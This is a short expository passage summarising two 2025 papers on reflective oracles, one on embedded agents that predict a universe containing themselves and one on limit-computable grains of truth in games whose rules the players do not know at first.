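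*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines a related oracle for agents that treat themselves as part of the universe they predict, and proves that it exists. Such agents can take seriously the hypothesis that their universe contains others who reason as they do. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends reflective oracles to games with many possible actions and observations, including games whose rules the players do not know at first. It also develops limit-computable versions, meaning that a program can approach the right answers through successive guesses, though in general nobody can tell when a guess is close enough.
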